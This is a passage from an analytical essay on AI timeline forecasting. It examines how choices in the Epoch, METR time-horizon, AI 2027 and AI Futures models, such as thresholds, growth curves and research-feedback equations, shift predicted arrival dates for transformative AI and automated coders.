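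A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its loss measures how badly it does so. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because human writing is never fully predictable. The excess above that minimum measures how far the model's text differs from human text, per token. A perfectly rational judge who starts with even odds and wants to be 90% sure has to reach odds of nine to one. Since the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2, the judge needs roughly this many tokens:

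tokens needed = 2.2 / excess loss

The judge needs about 22 tokens if the excess is 0.1 and 2,200 if it is 0.001. Human judges are slower, so Epoch multiplied the result by a slowdown factor with an 80% range of 6.6 to 433. Epoch counted an AI as transformative if it could fool a human judge for the length of an average scientific paper.

The link to computation comes from the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind fitted to more than 400 language models. Its exponents imply that making the excess loss ten times smaller takes about three million times (6.5 orders of magnitude) as much computation. A tenfold error in either the length of text or the judge's slowness therefore makes the estimated computation requirement wrong by the same factor of three million.

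Epoch combined this requirement with projections of spending, hardware and algorithms, and lowered the probability of requirements that past training runs had already met. The resulting median was 2033, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 79% chance by 2100. Convergence Analysis then changed the two guessed inputs. The table's middle column is calculated from the exponents and the midpoint of each range.

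| Assumption | Extra computation needed | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's own settings | None | 2033 |
| Judges are 5 to 100 times slower than ideal | 2.5 orders of magnitude | 2039 |
| The AI must fool a judge for ten papers, not one | 6.5 orders of magnitude | 2057 |
| Judges are 2 to 5 times slower than ideal | 8 orders of magnitude | 2076 |

Convergence Analysis didn't find any of these settings wildly implausible. The last is the hardest to accept, since it assumes people are nearly ideal judges, but the second and third are matters of ordinary disagreement. Changes in the other direction made much less difference, because Epoch's calculation already takes into account that transformative AI hasn't arrived. The earliest median Convergence Analysis could produce was 2025.

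Epoch has described an experiment that could measure the slowdown factor, but whether the right length is one paper or ten is a decision about what counts as good enough, which no experiment could determine.

The part of the method based on measurement has also changed. In April 2024 Epoch reconstructed DeepMind's data from a published graph and found that the original law didn't fit them. When Convergence Analysis put the corrected law into a second version of Epoch's model, the median requirement fell from 10³⁶ operations to 10³⁴, which moved the median date from 2054 to 2044. With the original law, this second version gave a date 21 years later than the online version, probably partly because it used different values for the same two guesses.

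Epoch calls its requirement an upper bound, since AI might transform science long before it could imitate scientists perfectly. This is plausible, but it assumes that an AI indistinguishable from a scientist is as competent as one. That assumption is open to doubt, because a paper can read exactly like real research and still report experiments that nobody carried out.

### Benchmark tasks and real jobs

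The AI Futures Project dropped brain comparisons for its own model. In December 2025 the group wrote that benchmark trends had become better evidence of how much effective compute AGI needs. Using METR's time-horizon trend requires choosing what length of task counts as enough.

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, set different thresholds for a superhuman coder in the AI 2027 model. Lifland chose 10 years of working time and Jurkovic chose 1.5 months, both at an 80% success rate. At 2,000 working hours a year, the thresholds are 20,000 hours and about 250 hours, or 6.3 doublings apart.

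Lifland started from real work. He thought that an AI which could fairly consistently finish projects that take top engineers six months should be able to automate large coding projects. He then raised the figure to 10 years to allow for the differences between METR's test and a real job:

- Tasks in the test come with clear feedback, while engineers often have to work out for themselves whether they have succeeded.
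- Experts who knew the code would have been faster than METR's human testers. On some real problems in METR's own software, outside testers took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.
- On the other side, some of the test's scoring was stricter than real work would be, which was a reason to lower the threshold.

This conversion from real work to test scores multiplies Lifland's threshold by 20, which accounts for 4.3 of the 6.3 doublings between his threshold and Jurkovic's. Most of the gap could therefore come from how they interpret test scores rather than from how long they think coding projects take.

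Jurkovic argued that an AI might beat people at many coding tasks once its time horizon reached about 90 minutes, because METR's human testers had a horizon no longer than that. He considered 10 years a sensible upper limit for the horizon required, and thought that an AI with a one-month horizon could probably automate large parts of AI research with a little help from colleagues. But a superhuman coder has to manage without that help, which weakens the argument.

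Neither forecaster was confident. Lifland's 80% range was one month to 1,200 years, which includes Jurkovic's median. Jurkovic's was 16 hours to two years, so he saw less than a 10% chance that the threshold is as high as Lifland's median.

Later evidence supports Lifland's view that the kind of task matters a lot. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimated that the 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks with easily checked results than on METR's tasks. Redwood had expected a factor of about four. An AI can therefore have very different horizons on different parts of the same job, and a forecaster who sets a single threshold has to decide which part will limit the AI. The estimate doesn't show how much shorter the horizon is on the vague, hard-to-check work that worried Lifland.

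The disagreement has continued in the group's newer model. In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut his requirement for an automated coder from three years to one, on the assumption that the test understates what AI can do in a real company and so a lower score is enough. Lifland's requirement at the time was 125 years. In an AI Futures Project discussion, he said they differed because Kokotajlo accepted a lower success rate and thought the tasks themselves were shorter.

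Part of that second difference comes from how task length is counted. If 50 engineers build a system in two and a half years, the project takes 125 years of human labour. A forecaster could defend either number as the length of the task, and the two are more than five doublings apart. Kokotajlo also argued that an automated coder might not need to handle the longest projects if its horizon were growing faster than the work it had to do. Lifland said he didn't fully understand this argument.

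Raising the threshold from one year to 125 years adds seven doublings, which would delay the automated coder by 31 months if each took 4.5 months. In the AI Futures Model, with Kokotajlo's other settings, the same change delayed it by only 14 months, from October 2028 to December 2029, because later doublings take less time. The earlier AI 2027 model had the same property. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the 80-fold gap between Lifland's and Jurkovic's thresholds adds less than eight months, compared with 28 months under steady growth. titotal showed that the superexponential curve in that model reaches infinity at a fixed date, so even a threshold of a trillion years would be reached before the end of 2029. The threshold has little effect in such a model only because the growth curve determines the date instead.

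There may also be no task length that separates AI from a good engineer. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* points out that people don't usually judge human intelligence by task length. Plenty of teenagers write stories longer than any Shakespeare play, but Shakespeare's writing is better. If AI also comes to be limited by the quality of its work rather than the length, its time horizon could rise very quickly without its work getting much better.

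### The effect of definitions

Thresholds are harder to set when the milestone is vague. Kokotajlo and colleagues described the automated coder milestone as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A reader objected that no company faces this choice. A long period could also separate the time when losing the engineers would be a disaster from the time when nobody would miss them, and forecasters could pick different points in that period. The AI Futures Project accepted the criticism but said the alternatives it had considered all seemed worse.

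Another reader made a similar complaint about defining AGI as AI that matches top experts at "virtually all cognitive tasks". If the last few per cent of tasks are the hardest, the date depends heavily on whether "virtually all" means 98% or 99%.

Wording can matter even when two definitions seem to describe the same thing. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers included some questions about when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help, and others about when machines could do this for every occupation. As the AI Futures Project notes, the median forecast was 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation.

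The difference of 69 years is hard to justify. An occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they should be able to do every job. The survey also told respondents to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether employers would adopt it. Some may have considered adoption anyway, because "full automation" suggests changes in workplaces. Respondents also gave very different answers when asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year than when asked for the year that matched a given probability.

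The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 2016 and 2022 rounds also produced gaps of more than 60 years. By comparison, the median for every task moved by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The date for every occupation can't be later than the date for every task, so at least one of the medians must be wrong, and averaging 2047 and 2116 wouldn't fix the error.

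## Which growth curve to extend into the future

Once a modeller has set a threshold for the time horizon, the date depends on the curve used to extend METR's series to that threshold. The modeller has to decide which part of the series shows the real rate of growth, and whether growth will stay steady, speed up or level off.

### How METR measures the doubling time

METR takes the geometric mean of skilled professionals' successful times as the length of each of its roughly 230 tasks, which range from a second to more than 20 hours. Where nobody has succeeded, a researcher estimates the length instead. Each AI system tries every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

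chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the 50% time horizon, since the fraction equals 1/2 when t equals h. β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a tenth of the 50% horizon if β is 0.6. Claude Opus 4.6 was close to this, with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour.

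METR then plots the 50% horizons of leading models against their release dates. On a logarithmic scale, steady growth makes a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, estimated a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and noted that growth might have sped up since 2024. METR repeated the estimate with more tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and the result depended heavily on the line's start date. The last three columns below are calculated from the doubling times. The waits start from the 320-minute horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in *Time Horizon 1.1*.

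| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | Wait for a horizon of one month (167 hours) | Wait for a horizon of ten years (20,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 2.7 years | 6.4 years |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 1.8 years | 4.3 years |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 1.2 years | 2.9 years |

The choice of tasks also affects the measured growth rate. With the older set, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. On the new set, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the growth line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR had reused its old scores for the three earliest models.

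Several reasons favor the long series. A main author of the original paper argued in a note for METR (2026) on the measure's limits that the long-run slope, one doubling every six to seven months, mattered more than any model's exact horizon. The tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so moderate errors in timing them have little effect on a slope fitted across the whole range.

titotal pointed out that release dates can exaggerate recent growth. OpenAI reportedly released GPT-4 seven months after finishing its main training run, while xAI released Grok 3 after about one month. If that delay shrank from seven months to one over the 32 months between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the models released in those 32 months represent 38 months of development. A doubling time of 131 days would then really be about 156. titotal offered his own version of this adjustment only as an illustration,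 since GPT-4 probably improved during the seven months.

Kokotajlo gave another reason in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post. In 2024, companies began rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. They can't keep expanding it at that pace once it takes up most of their training computation, so he expected growth to fall back towards the long-run rate. He thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not.

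Between early 2025 and May 2026, the best 80% horizon rose from 15 minutes to the Mythos preview's 3 hours and 6 minutes. That is 3.6 doublings in about 14 months, or roughly one every four months, although METR changed its tasks in between. A forecaster who used the seven-month trend in early 2025 would have expected about one hour. The faster rate is therefore the better guide to the next year or so, but this is weak evidence about the next ten years.

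### METR's test of its own assumptions

Alexander Barry's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) examines how much the measured horizons depend on METR's statistical choices. Barry wrote it after METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, a penalty term that had made every success curve slightly too flat. Removing the term lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

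The fitted curve is oddly sensitive to results on easy tasks. AI systems sometimes fail at tasks that take a person only a few minutes, and the standard curve can fit those failures only by becoming flatter everywhere. Barry altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this strictly improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

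He then tried about ten other ways of fitting the success rates. Reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. To compare the methods, he left out one family of related tasks at a time and checked how well each method predicted the results for that family. A version of METR's curve with a single slope for all models predicted best, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information.

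Other changes also mostly lowered the newest 50% horizons:

- **Private tasks only.** Leaving out the tasks that METR had published cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Most other models changed by 5% to 10%. The drop came almost entirely from a few machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on them, and Barry thought the high scores looked legitimate.
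- **Errors in task length.** He estimated that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The longest tasks in a noisy set are usually overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, but with so much uncertainty that he couldn't rule out no effect at all.
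- **A cap on task length.** Treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task reduced recent horizons by 10% to 15%.

Barry considered the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these. METR's published error bars already include that uncertainty, and often range from half the estimate to twice the estimate.

The study gives no revised doubling times, but a rough estimate is possible. With private tasks only and the correction for noise, the standard method puts Opus 4.6 at 5 hours and 20 minutes, which is less than half the published figure, or 1.2 doublings lower. Two years of growth at 89 days per doubling contain 8.2 doublings, and taking 1.2 off the end would lengthen the doubling time to about 104 days. This is still much shorter than 196 days, so errors of this size would not eliminate the recent speed-up.

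An error that grew with task length could distort the estimated growth rate more. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Tom Cunningham of METR pointed out that if researchers consistently misjudged the length of the others, METR could be wrong about how much growth sped up in 2025.

For timeline models that use the 80% horizon, such as the AI 2027 model, most of Barry's corrections raise the present estimate of that horizon, which would make the forecast date slightly earlier.

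### A curve that reaches infinity

The AI 2027 model split most of its probability between steady growth and the superexponential curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. A short derivation shows why that curve reaches infinity in finite time.

Let T0 be the time the first doubling takes and a the fraction by which each later doubling is shorter. The second doubling takes T0 × (1 − a), the third takes T0 × (1 − a)², and so on. The time needed for n doublings is a geometric series:

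time = T0 × (1 − (1 − a)^n) / a

As n grows, (1 − a)^n shrinks towards zero and the total approaches T0 / a, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. With the AI 2027 model's central values, T0 = 4.5 months and a = 0.1, that limit is 45 months, or January 2029 if the count starts at the forecast's publication in April 2025. The table starts from the model's 15-minute horizon and leaves out the model's further speed-up from AI helping with research.

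| Horizon reached | Doublings | Steady growth | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 5 | 22.5 months | 18.4 months |
| 256 hours | 10 | 45 months | 29.3 months |
| 131 working years | 20 | 7.5 years | 39.5 months |
| 137 million working years | 40 | 15 years | 44.3 months |

Solving the equation for the horizon H at time t, with H0 as the starting horizon, gives:

H = H0 × (1 − a × t / T0)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − a))

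With a = 0.1, the exponent is about −6.6. The bracket falls to zero at 45 months, and the horizon becomes infinite. After that the bracket is negative and the formula gives complex numbers, which are meaningless as horizons. titotal got one when he calculated the horizon for 2030. He accepted that a modeller could defend such a curve as an approximation over a short period, but wanted evidence for choosing it.

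The curve reaches infinity after a time of T0 / a, where T0 is the first doubling time and a is the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. The starting level and the threshold don't affect that date. METR's data constrain T0 but barely constrain a, and the result is sensitive to a. If T0 is 4.5 months, the curve reaches infinity in 90 months when a is 5%, 56 months when it is 8% and 30 months when it is 15%. The original model fixed a at 10% in every superexponential run, though Lifland gave it a range in his later update.

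A Reddit user, mambo-12345, illustrated the problem by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The simulation's most common arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035. The change adds about 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years at a steady 4.5 months each. On the superexponential curve with central values, the extra doublings delay Lifland's ten-year threshold by only eight months.

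AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that the test lowers the AI's time horizon but wrongly leaves its doubling time unchanged. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a much weaker AI should also have a much longer doubling time. The whole curve should therefore move to the right, so that the doubling time is 4.5 months only once the horizon reaches 15 minutes.

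The reply is sound, because extending the rule backwards over 36 doublings gives a first doubling time of about 16 years, and the curve then takes more than 160 years to reach infinity. The nanosecond test therefore shows that modelers can't expect sensible answers if they vary the starting horizon and doubling time independently, but it doesn't show that the curve is absurd. The main difficulty remains, because someone who accepts today's measured horizon and doubling time still has to guess the value of a.

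### Different curves through the same points

titotal fitted two curves to the 11 points in METR's series at the time. One was the superexponential curve, with a first doubling time of 4.6 months and each doubling 8.4% shorter than the last. The other, which he called "quadexp", also speeds up but never becomes infinite. Both have three adjustable parameters, and he found a negligible difference in how well they fit. Yet the first gives an infinite horizon by 2030 and the second a horizon of a few months.

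METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential fitted the models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. A hyperbola, like the AI 2027 curve, reaches infinity at a fixed date, but its worse fit doesn't rule out the AI 2027 curve. On the simplest hyperbola, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. On the AI 2027 curve, each doubling takes only 10% less time, so over a dozen doublings it looks much more like an exponential.

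titotal then drew six curves, each with a story about which data to trust. He endorsed none of them and didn't consider them equally likely. The dates are when each curve reaches the two thresholds for a superhuman coder in the AI 2027 model.

| Assumption about growth | Jurkovic's threshold (1.5 months) | Lifland's threshold (10 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
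| AI 2027 superexponential, with faster research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Steady growth at the 2024–2025 rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| titotal's "quadexp" curve | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Steady growth at METR's long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

When he published them in June 2025, the dates ranged from about a year away to never. The modellers didn't dispute the point, and the AI Futures Project wrote that this part of the critique would have suited its own blog.

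Later measurements are strong evidence against the two fastest curves, which predicted an 80% horizon of about 250 hours by mid-2026. That is roughly 80 times what METR reported for Mythos in May. The slower accelerating curve, both steady curves and the one that levels off are harder to tell apart, and their dates for reaching Jurkovic's lower threshold still range from 2027 to never. The data therefore rule out some curves, but mostly those that predict dramatic change within a year.

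### Why early data can't show where growth will stop

The last of titotal's six curves is logistic, so it starts out like an exponential and then flattens towards a ceiling. Many technologies have followed such a curve, and so do scores on most AI tests. He arbitrarily set the ceiling at 10 hours because he thought the data couldn't determine it.

The reason is clear from the formula. If E is the horizon that pure exponential growth would give and L is the ceiling, the logistic horizon is:

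H = E / (1 + E / L)

Suppose E is 3 hours. A ceiling L of 100 hours lowers the horizon by 3%, to 2 hours and 55 minutes. A ceiling of 10,000 hours lowers it by 0.03%, or about three seconds. METR's error bars often span a factor of two in each direction, so it couldn't detect either effect. The ceiling halves the horizon only when E reaches L. At four months per doubling, E would take about 20 months to climb from 3 hours to 100. Several models in a row with horizons below the exponential trend might reveal the ceiling somewhat earlier, but not when the curve has barely begun to bend.

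METR avoids fitting a logistic curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing, and because small changes in early data can greatly change the ceiling of the fitted curve.

titotal found an example in the AI 2027 forecast's second method, which used RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. The forecasters wanted to know when AI would score 1.5, their estimate of the best human performance. They assumed a ceiling of 2.0 and fitted the rest of the curve. When titotal let the data choose the ceiling, the fit put AI close to its maximum already. The forecasters had tried ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25 and found that the date changed little, but every one of those is above the score they were waiting for. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never have reached it.

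This does not show that a ceiling is near. Steady growth so far is compatible with a ceiling at 20 hours, a ceiling at 20,000 hours or no ceiling at all, and a forecaster who gives one of these a high probability needs a reason from outside the data series.

### The argument for infinite horizons

The modellers' main case for superexponential growth doesn't rest on past data. The AI Futures Project agreed with titotal that the recent speed-up is only weak evidence for such growth. It also conceded that the original write-up had argued for superexponential growth poorly. Even so, it concluded that it should have given superexponential growth a higher probability than the original 45%.

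Its first argument comes from METR's own paper. If a future AI can do everything that human experts can do, on tasks of any length, with at least an 80% success rate, then its 80% horizon is infinite, because no task is long enough to bring its success rate below 80%. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if anyone ever builds such an AI, growth must at some point become faster than exponential.

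titotal had found the idea of an infinite horizon hard to accept, since taken literally it describes a task that a person could finish only with infinite time. The modellers thought that this objection came from treating the horizon as a measure of difficulty, such as the number of steps in a task. Some problems would remain too difficult for any AI. But on a scale defined relative to people, an AI only has to match people at every length, and it needs no ability to solve arbitrarily hard problems.

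A stronger objection is that METR scores AI on absolute success, not on whether it beats a person. Human testers also fail more often as tasks get longer. An AI could outperform people at every task length and still succeed less than 80% of the time on very long tasks, which would make its 80% time horizon finite. The original AI 2027 write-up already acknowledged this.

In response, the modellers considered three possibilities for an AI with better long-term planning than people. Its success rate might rise with task length, fall but level off above 80%, or eventually fall below 80%. Only the last gives a finite horizon, and they considered it the least likely, though not negligible. Unlike METR, they also specified that the AI must work at least as fast as a typical engineer, with computing power in proportion to the human staff on the task. Longer tasks therefore come with more time and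 computation.

They supported this with a thought experiment about human programmers sped up 100-fold. In the time allowed for one attempt at a task, these programmers could make 100. If each attempt had only a 2% chance of success, they would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the programmers can tell when they have succeeded. Both assumptions are doubtful for the longest projects, where one missing skill could spoil every attempt and a mistake might not show for years.

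Their second argument is that later doublings should be easier because they depend on more widely useful skills. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly requires more specialised knowledge, and there are many kinds of it to learn. Going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly requires planning, dividing work into parts, and noticing and correcting mistakes. These skills apply to almost every long project and to the smaller projects within it, so improving them should help with many long tasks at once.

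titotal had doubted a version of this argument. Current AI systems learn from enormous numbers of examples, and there are far more examples and tutorials for short jobs than for long ones. An amateur might manage a one-week job by following tutorials, while a one-year job needs somebody with years of experience. If so, later doublings could get harder. Neither side had measured how the difficulty changes with length, and both relied largely on their impressions of human work.

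Lifland used his impressions to estimate how hard it would be for AI to progress from 1-hour to 4-hour tasks, from 1 week to 4 weeks, and from 1 year to 4 years, without checking what his estimates implied for the model. His estimates for hours and weeks implied that each doubling of task length is about 7% easier than the last, while those for weeks and years implied about 30%. No single percentage fits both, and he concluded that the model's curve sped up too much at short horizons relative to long ones. The group kept the simple curve for its next model, with a central value of 8%, because it found no better curve of similar simplicity.

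The infinite-horizon argument is fairly persuasive about where the curve must end up if AI eventually surpasses people at tasks of every length. It doesn't establish when that will happen or when the curve will start to bend. The modellers acknowledge that growth could remain close to exponential until shortly before that point, but they expect an earlier and more gradual change. Lifland guessed that substantial acceleration would begin at horizons of weeks to months.

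Suppose the horizon starts at 15 minutes and doubles every 4.5 months until it reaches a 40-hour week, which takes 33 months. If the next doubling also takes 4.5 months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite 78 months from the start. If each takes 30% less, it becomes infinite after 48 months, close to the 45 months of the AI 2027 curve. If the doubling time stays at 4.5 months, the horizon never becomes infinite. All three futures are identical for the first 33 months, so no one could distinguish them during that time, even with perfect measurements.

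It is also somewhat unclear what anyone would be measuring by then. METR's longest tasks take less than 30 hours and are self-contained, whereas most projects that last months involve other people. In its note, METR asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a person's job alone or would need the feedback a manager normally gives. It sees no right answer because it has no tasks that involve working with a person over several exchanges, and different reasonable ways of adding longer tasks could produce quite different trends.

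### How far the choice moves the date

Kokotajlo reported that replacing the superexponential curve in the AI Futures Model with a pure exponential, while keeping his other settings, moved the estimated arrival of an automated coder five years later, to 2034. When he also used the shorter doubling time of about four months seen since 2024, the estimate became 2030. Changing the doubling time therefore shifted the estimate by four years, nearly as much as changing the curve.

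The range is wider still when the rate of acceleration can vary. The METR note's main author thinks the infinite-horizon argument is good, but says there is little data on how superexponential growth will be. He found that changing this parameter alone can move the AI Futures Model's date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2050. This supports the weaker criticism of timeline models, since one barely measured number can move the result by 22 years. It doesn't by itself show that every value between those extremes is equally reasonable.

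Kokotajlo wasn't sure he should have kept his other settings fixed when he switched to an exponential. Someone who makes that switch may also have changed their mind about what a time horizon means. If AI can surpass people on tasks of every length only by reaching an infinite horizon, a one-year horizon may be a sign that the final acceleration is close. There is less reason to think one year is enough if horizons will keep doubling at the same pace, so the threshold may have to change along with the curve.

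## How models treat research inputs and AI that speeds up its own development

Several timeline models estimate AI progress from research inputs instead of extending a trend over time. In these models, computation and researchers produce better software, which gets more capable AI out of the same chips, and that AI adds to the research labour. The predicted date depends on how strong this loop is and how long companies can keep adding chips and staff.

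### The growth equation

Most of these models adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones used in 1995 to describe innovation in general. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI companies. Slightly rearranged, their version is:

growth rate of A = θ × F^λ / A^β

A is software efficiency, so if A doubles, a company needs half as much computation for the same result. F is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. λ describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate of A. λ is lower if researchers get in one another's way. β describes diminishing returns, and a larger β means that each improvement adds more to the difficulty of the next.

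The ratio λ/β is the return to research. If effort grows steadily and the return is 1, software efficiency doubles each time effort doubles. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate the return by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In their rough figures, both triple every year, which gives a return of 1.

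Research effort combines labour, L, with compute for experiments, K:

F = (γ × K^s + (1 − γ) × L^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

γ is the weight on compute, and σ describes how far labour can replace it. Suppose γ is one-half, compute stays fixed and research labour grows a hundredfold. Research effort rises about 30-fold if σ is 2, tenfold if σ is 1, and slightly less than twofold if σ is 0.5. In the last case, even unlimited labour would only double it.

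### When AI supplies the labour

Suppose AI doubles the speed of a company's research, so that software efficiency doubles in six months instead of twelve. From then on, AI supplies all the research labour, and the company adds no chips or people. Better software lets the company run more copies of the AI on the same chips, so labour grows in proportion to A. The rows of the table differ only in β, and all of them assume that λ is 1 and that compute for experiments never runs short.

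| Return to research (λ/β) | Fifth doubling takes | Tenth doubling takes | All ten take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 months | 28.5 months | 12.3 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.25 | 3.4 months | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |

The initial uplift is the same in every row, so a forecaster couldn't determine which row applies even from a perfect measurement of today's uplift. With a return of 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the one before, so growth slows. With a return of 1.25, each doubling takes 13% less time, and efficiency would become infinite after 46 months if nothing else limited it. The AI 2027 forecasters applied this same kind of curve to time horizons.

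A shortage of compute makes acceleration harder. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is above 1, λ only has to exceed β, as in the table. If σ equals 1, (1 − γ) × λ has to exceed β. With γ at one-half, even the values in the bottom row fall short, because 0.5 is less than 0.8. If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. Even a fixed human staff would then produce ever-faster progress, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

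While some research tasks still require people, the type of software improvement also matters. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes gains that provide more AI labour per chip from gains that reduce the share of tasks only people can do. The tasks in its model are complements, so more AI labour on some tasks is a poor substitute for progress on the rest. The model leaves out compute for experiments, so it can't show when a shortage of that compute would prevent acceleration.

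### Three models of the loop

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, Epoch's GATE and the AI Futures Model all include a feedback loop, but they differ in what feeds it.

| Model | Rests mainly on data | Rests mainly on judgement | Growth of compute and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | Trends in compute and algorithms | Compute needed for AGI; how gradually AI takes over research tasks | Compute has grown faster than Davidson expected |
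| GATE | Chip prices, world output, size of the labour force | Compute needed for full automation; several exponents | Compute follows from a planner's spending; no separate count of researchers |
| AI Futures Model | METR's time horizons; past compute and staffing | Required time horizon; acceleration of the trend; AI's research judgement | Separate projections for the leading company |

Davidson divided software and hardware research into many tasks. He took the compute requirement for AGI from a brain comparison like Cotra's, then forecast how much less effective compute AI would need to do 20% of the tasks. If the gap between the compute needed for 20% and for 100% of the tasks is large, AI can speed up research for a long time without replacing researchers. The share of tasks AI can do, the compute for running it and the compute for experiments together determine the research effort.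 According to the AI Futures Project, updating the model's inputs moves its median AGI date from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

In Epoch's model, described in *GATE* (2025), AI speeds up its own development by increasing the economic output available to invest in it. AI automates tasks across the economy, which raises output. An imaginary planner then divides that output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research to maximise the value of consumption over time. The modelled growth of compute is therefore what an ideal planner would choose, which may differ greatly from what companies will do.

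GATE's starting values are much better supported than its exponents. Its figure for computation per dollar comes from the price and speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip. For hardware research, the exponent λ is 0.14 by default, so doubling spending speeds up progress by 10%. But users can set λ anywhere from 0.0625 to 1, which gives a speed-up of between 4% and 100%.

GATE also treats the economy's tasks as complements. With its default setting, unlimited AI labour on a third of the tasks would multiply output by only about 1.9 if human labour on the rest stayed the same. Epoch based this setting on studies of the whole economy, so it is uncertain evidence about future AI.

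The AI Futures Model covers mainly what happens inside a leading AI company. Automated coding lets the company run experiments faster, but the benefit shrinks as compute for experiments runs short. The model therefore also includes research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and selecting and interpreting experiments. Better taste makes each experiment more informative, so it can speed up research when compute is scarce.

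The modellers used the speed at which AI had passed through the human range on other measures to estimate how quickly its taste would improve. With their median settings, each doubling of uplift would take 20% longer than the last if only taste improved after AI had taken over all the research. In 38% of simulations, the doublings got faster instead. Kokotajlo thought that, at this stage, disputes about how to model this period mattered more than evidence about particular parameters.

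The model assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Its median is late 2030, but Lifland set his own at mid-2032, partly because data might fall behind and partly to allow for unknown mistakes.

Projected compute and staff matter because their recent growth can't last. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the world's AI chip capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year and that staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. If a company of 2,000 people tripled every year, it would have 486,000 employees after five years. With a return to research of 1, if growth in all research inputs fell from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, software progress would eventually slow by the same amount, and software efficiency would double about every 20 months instead of every eight.

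### The AI 2027 speed-up rule

The older AI 2027 model had a simpler rule for how much AI speeds up research. In symbols:

speed = m0 × (mf / m0)^(p / pf)

Here m0 is the speed at the start of the forecast, mf is the speed when the superhuman coder arrives, and p/pf is the fraction of the necessary progress made so far. A speed of 2 means that algorithms improve twice as fast as they would without AI. The model averaged this speed with 1, because faster software research doesn't make compute grow faster. Both m0 and mf were estimates from judgement. The median m0 was about 1.1, and Lifland's median mf was 8.5.

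titotal ran the rule backwards and got a speed of about 0.6 for 2022. The unit of progress was a month at the 2024 rate, so research in 2022 would have run at only 0.6 of that rate. Going from 0.6 to the starting value of 1.1 is an increase of 83%, although titotal wrote 66%. Either figure conflicts with Jurkovic's belief that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. If the speed factor compares research with and without AI, 0.6 would also mean that the tools of 2022 slowed researchers down by 40%.

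titotal calculated that for the rule to give 1 in 2022 and 1.1 at the start of the forecast, the speed at the superhuman coder would have to be 1.17, which is hardly any speed-up. The AI Futures Project replied that the published code contained a bug. Lifland had meant to apply the rule to the part of the speed above 1:

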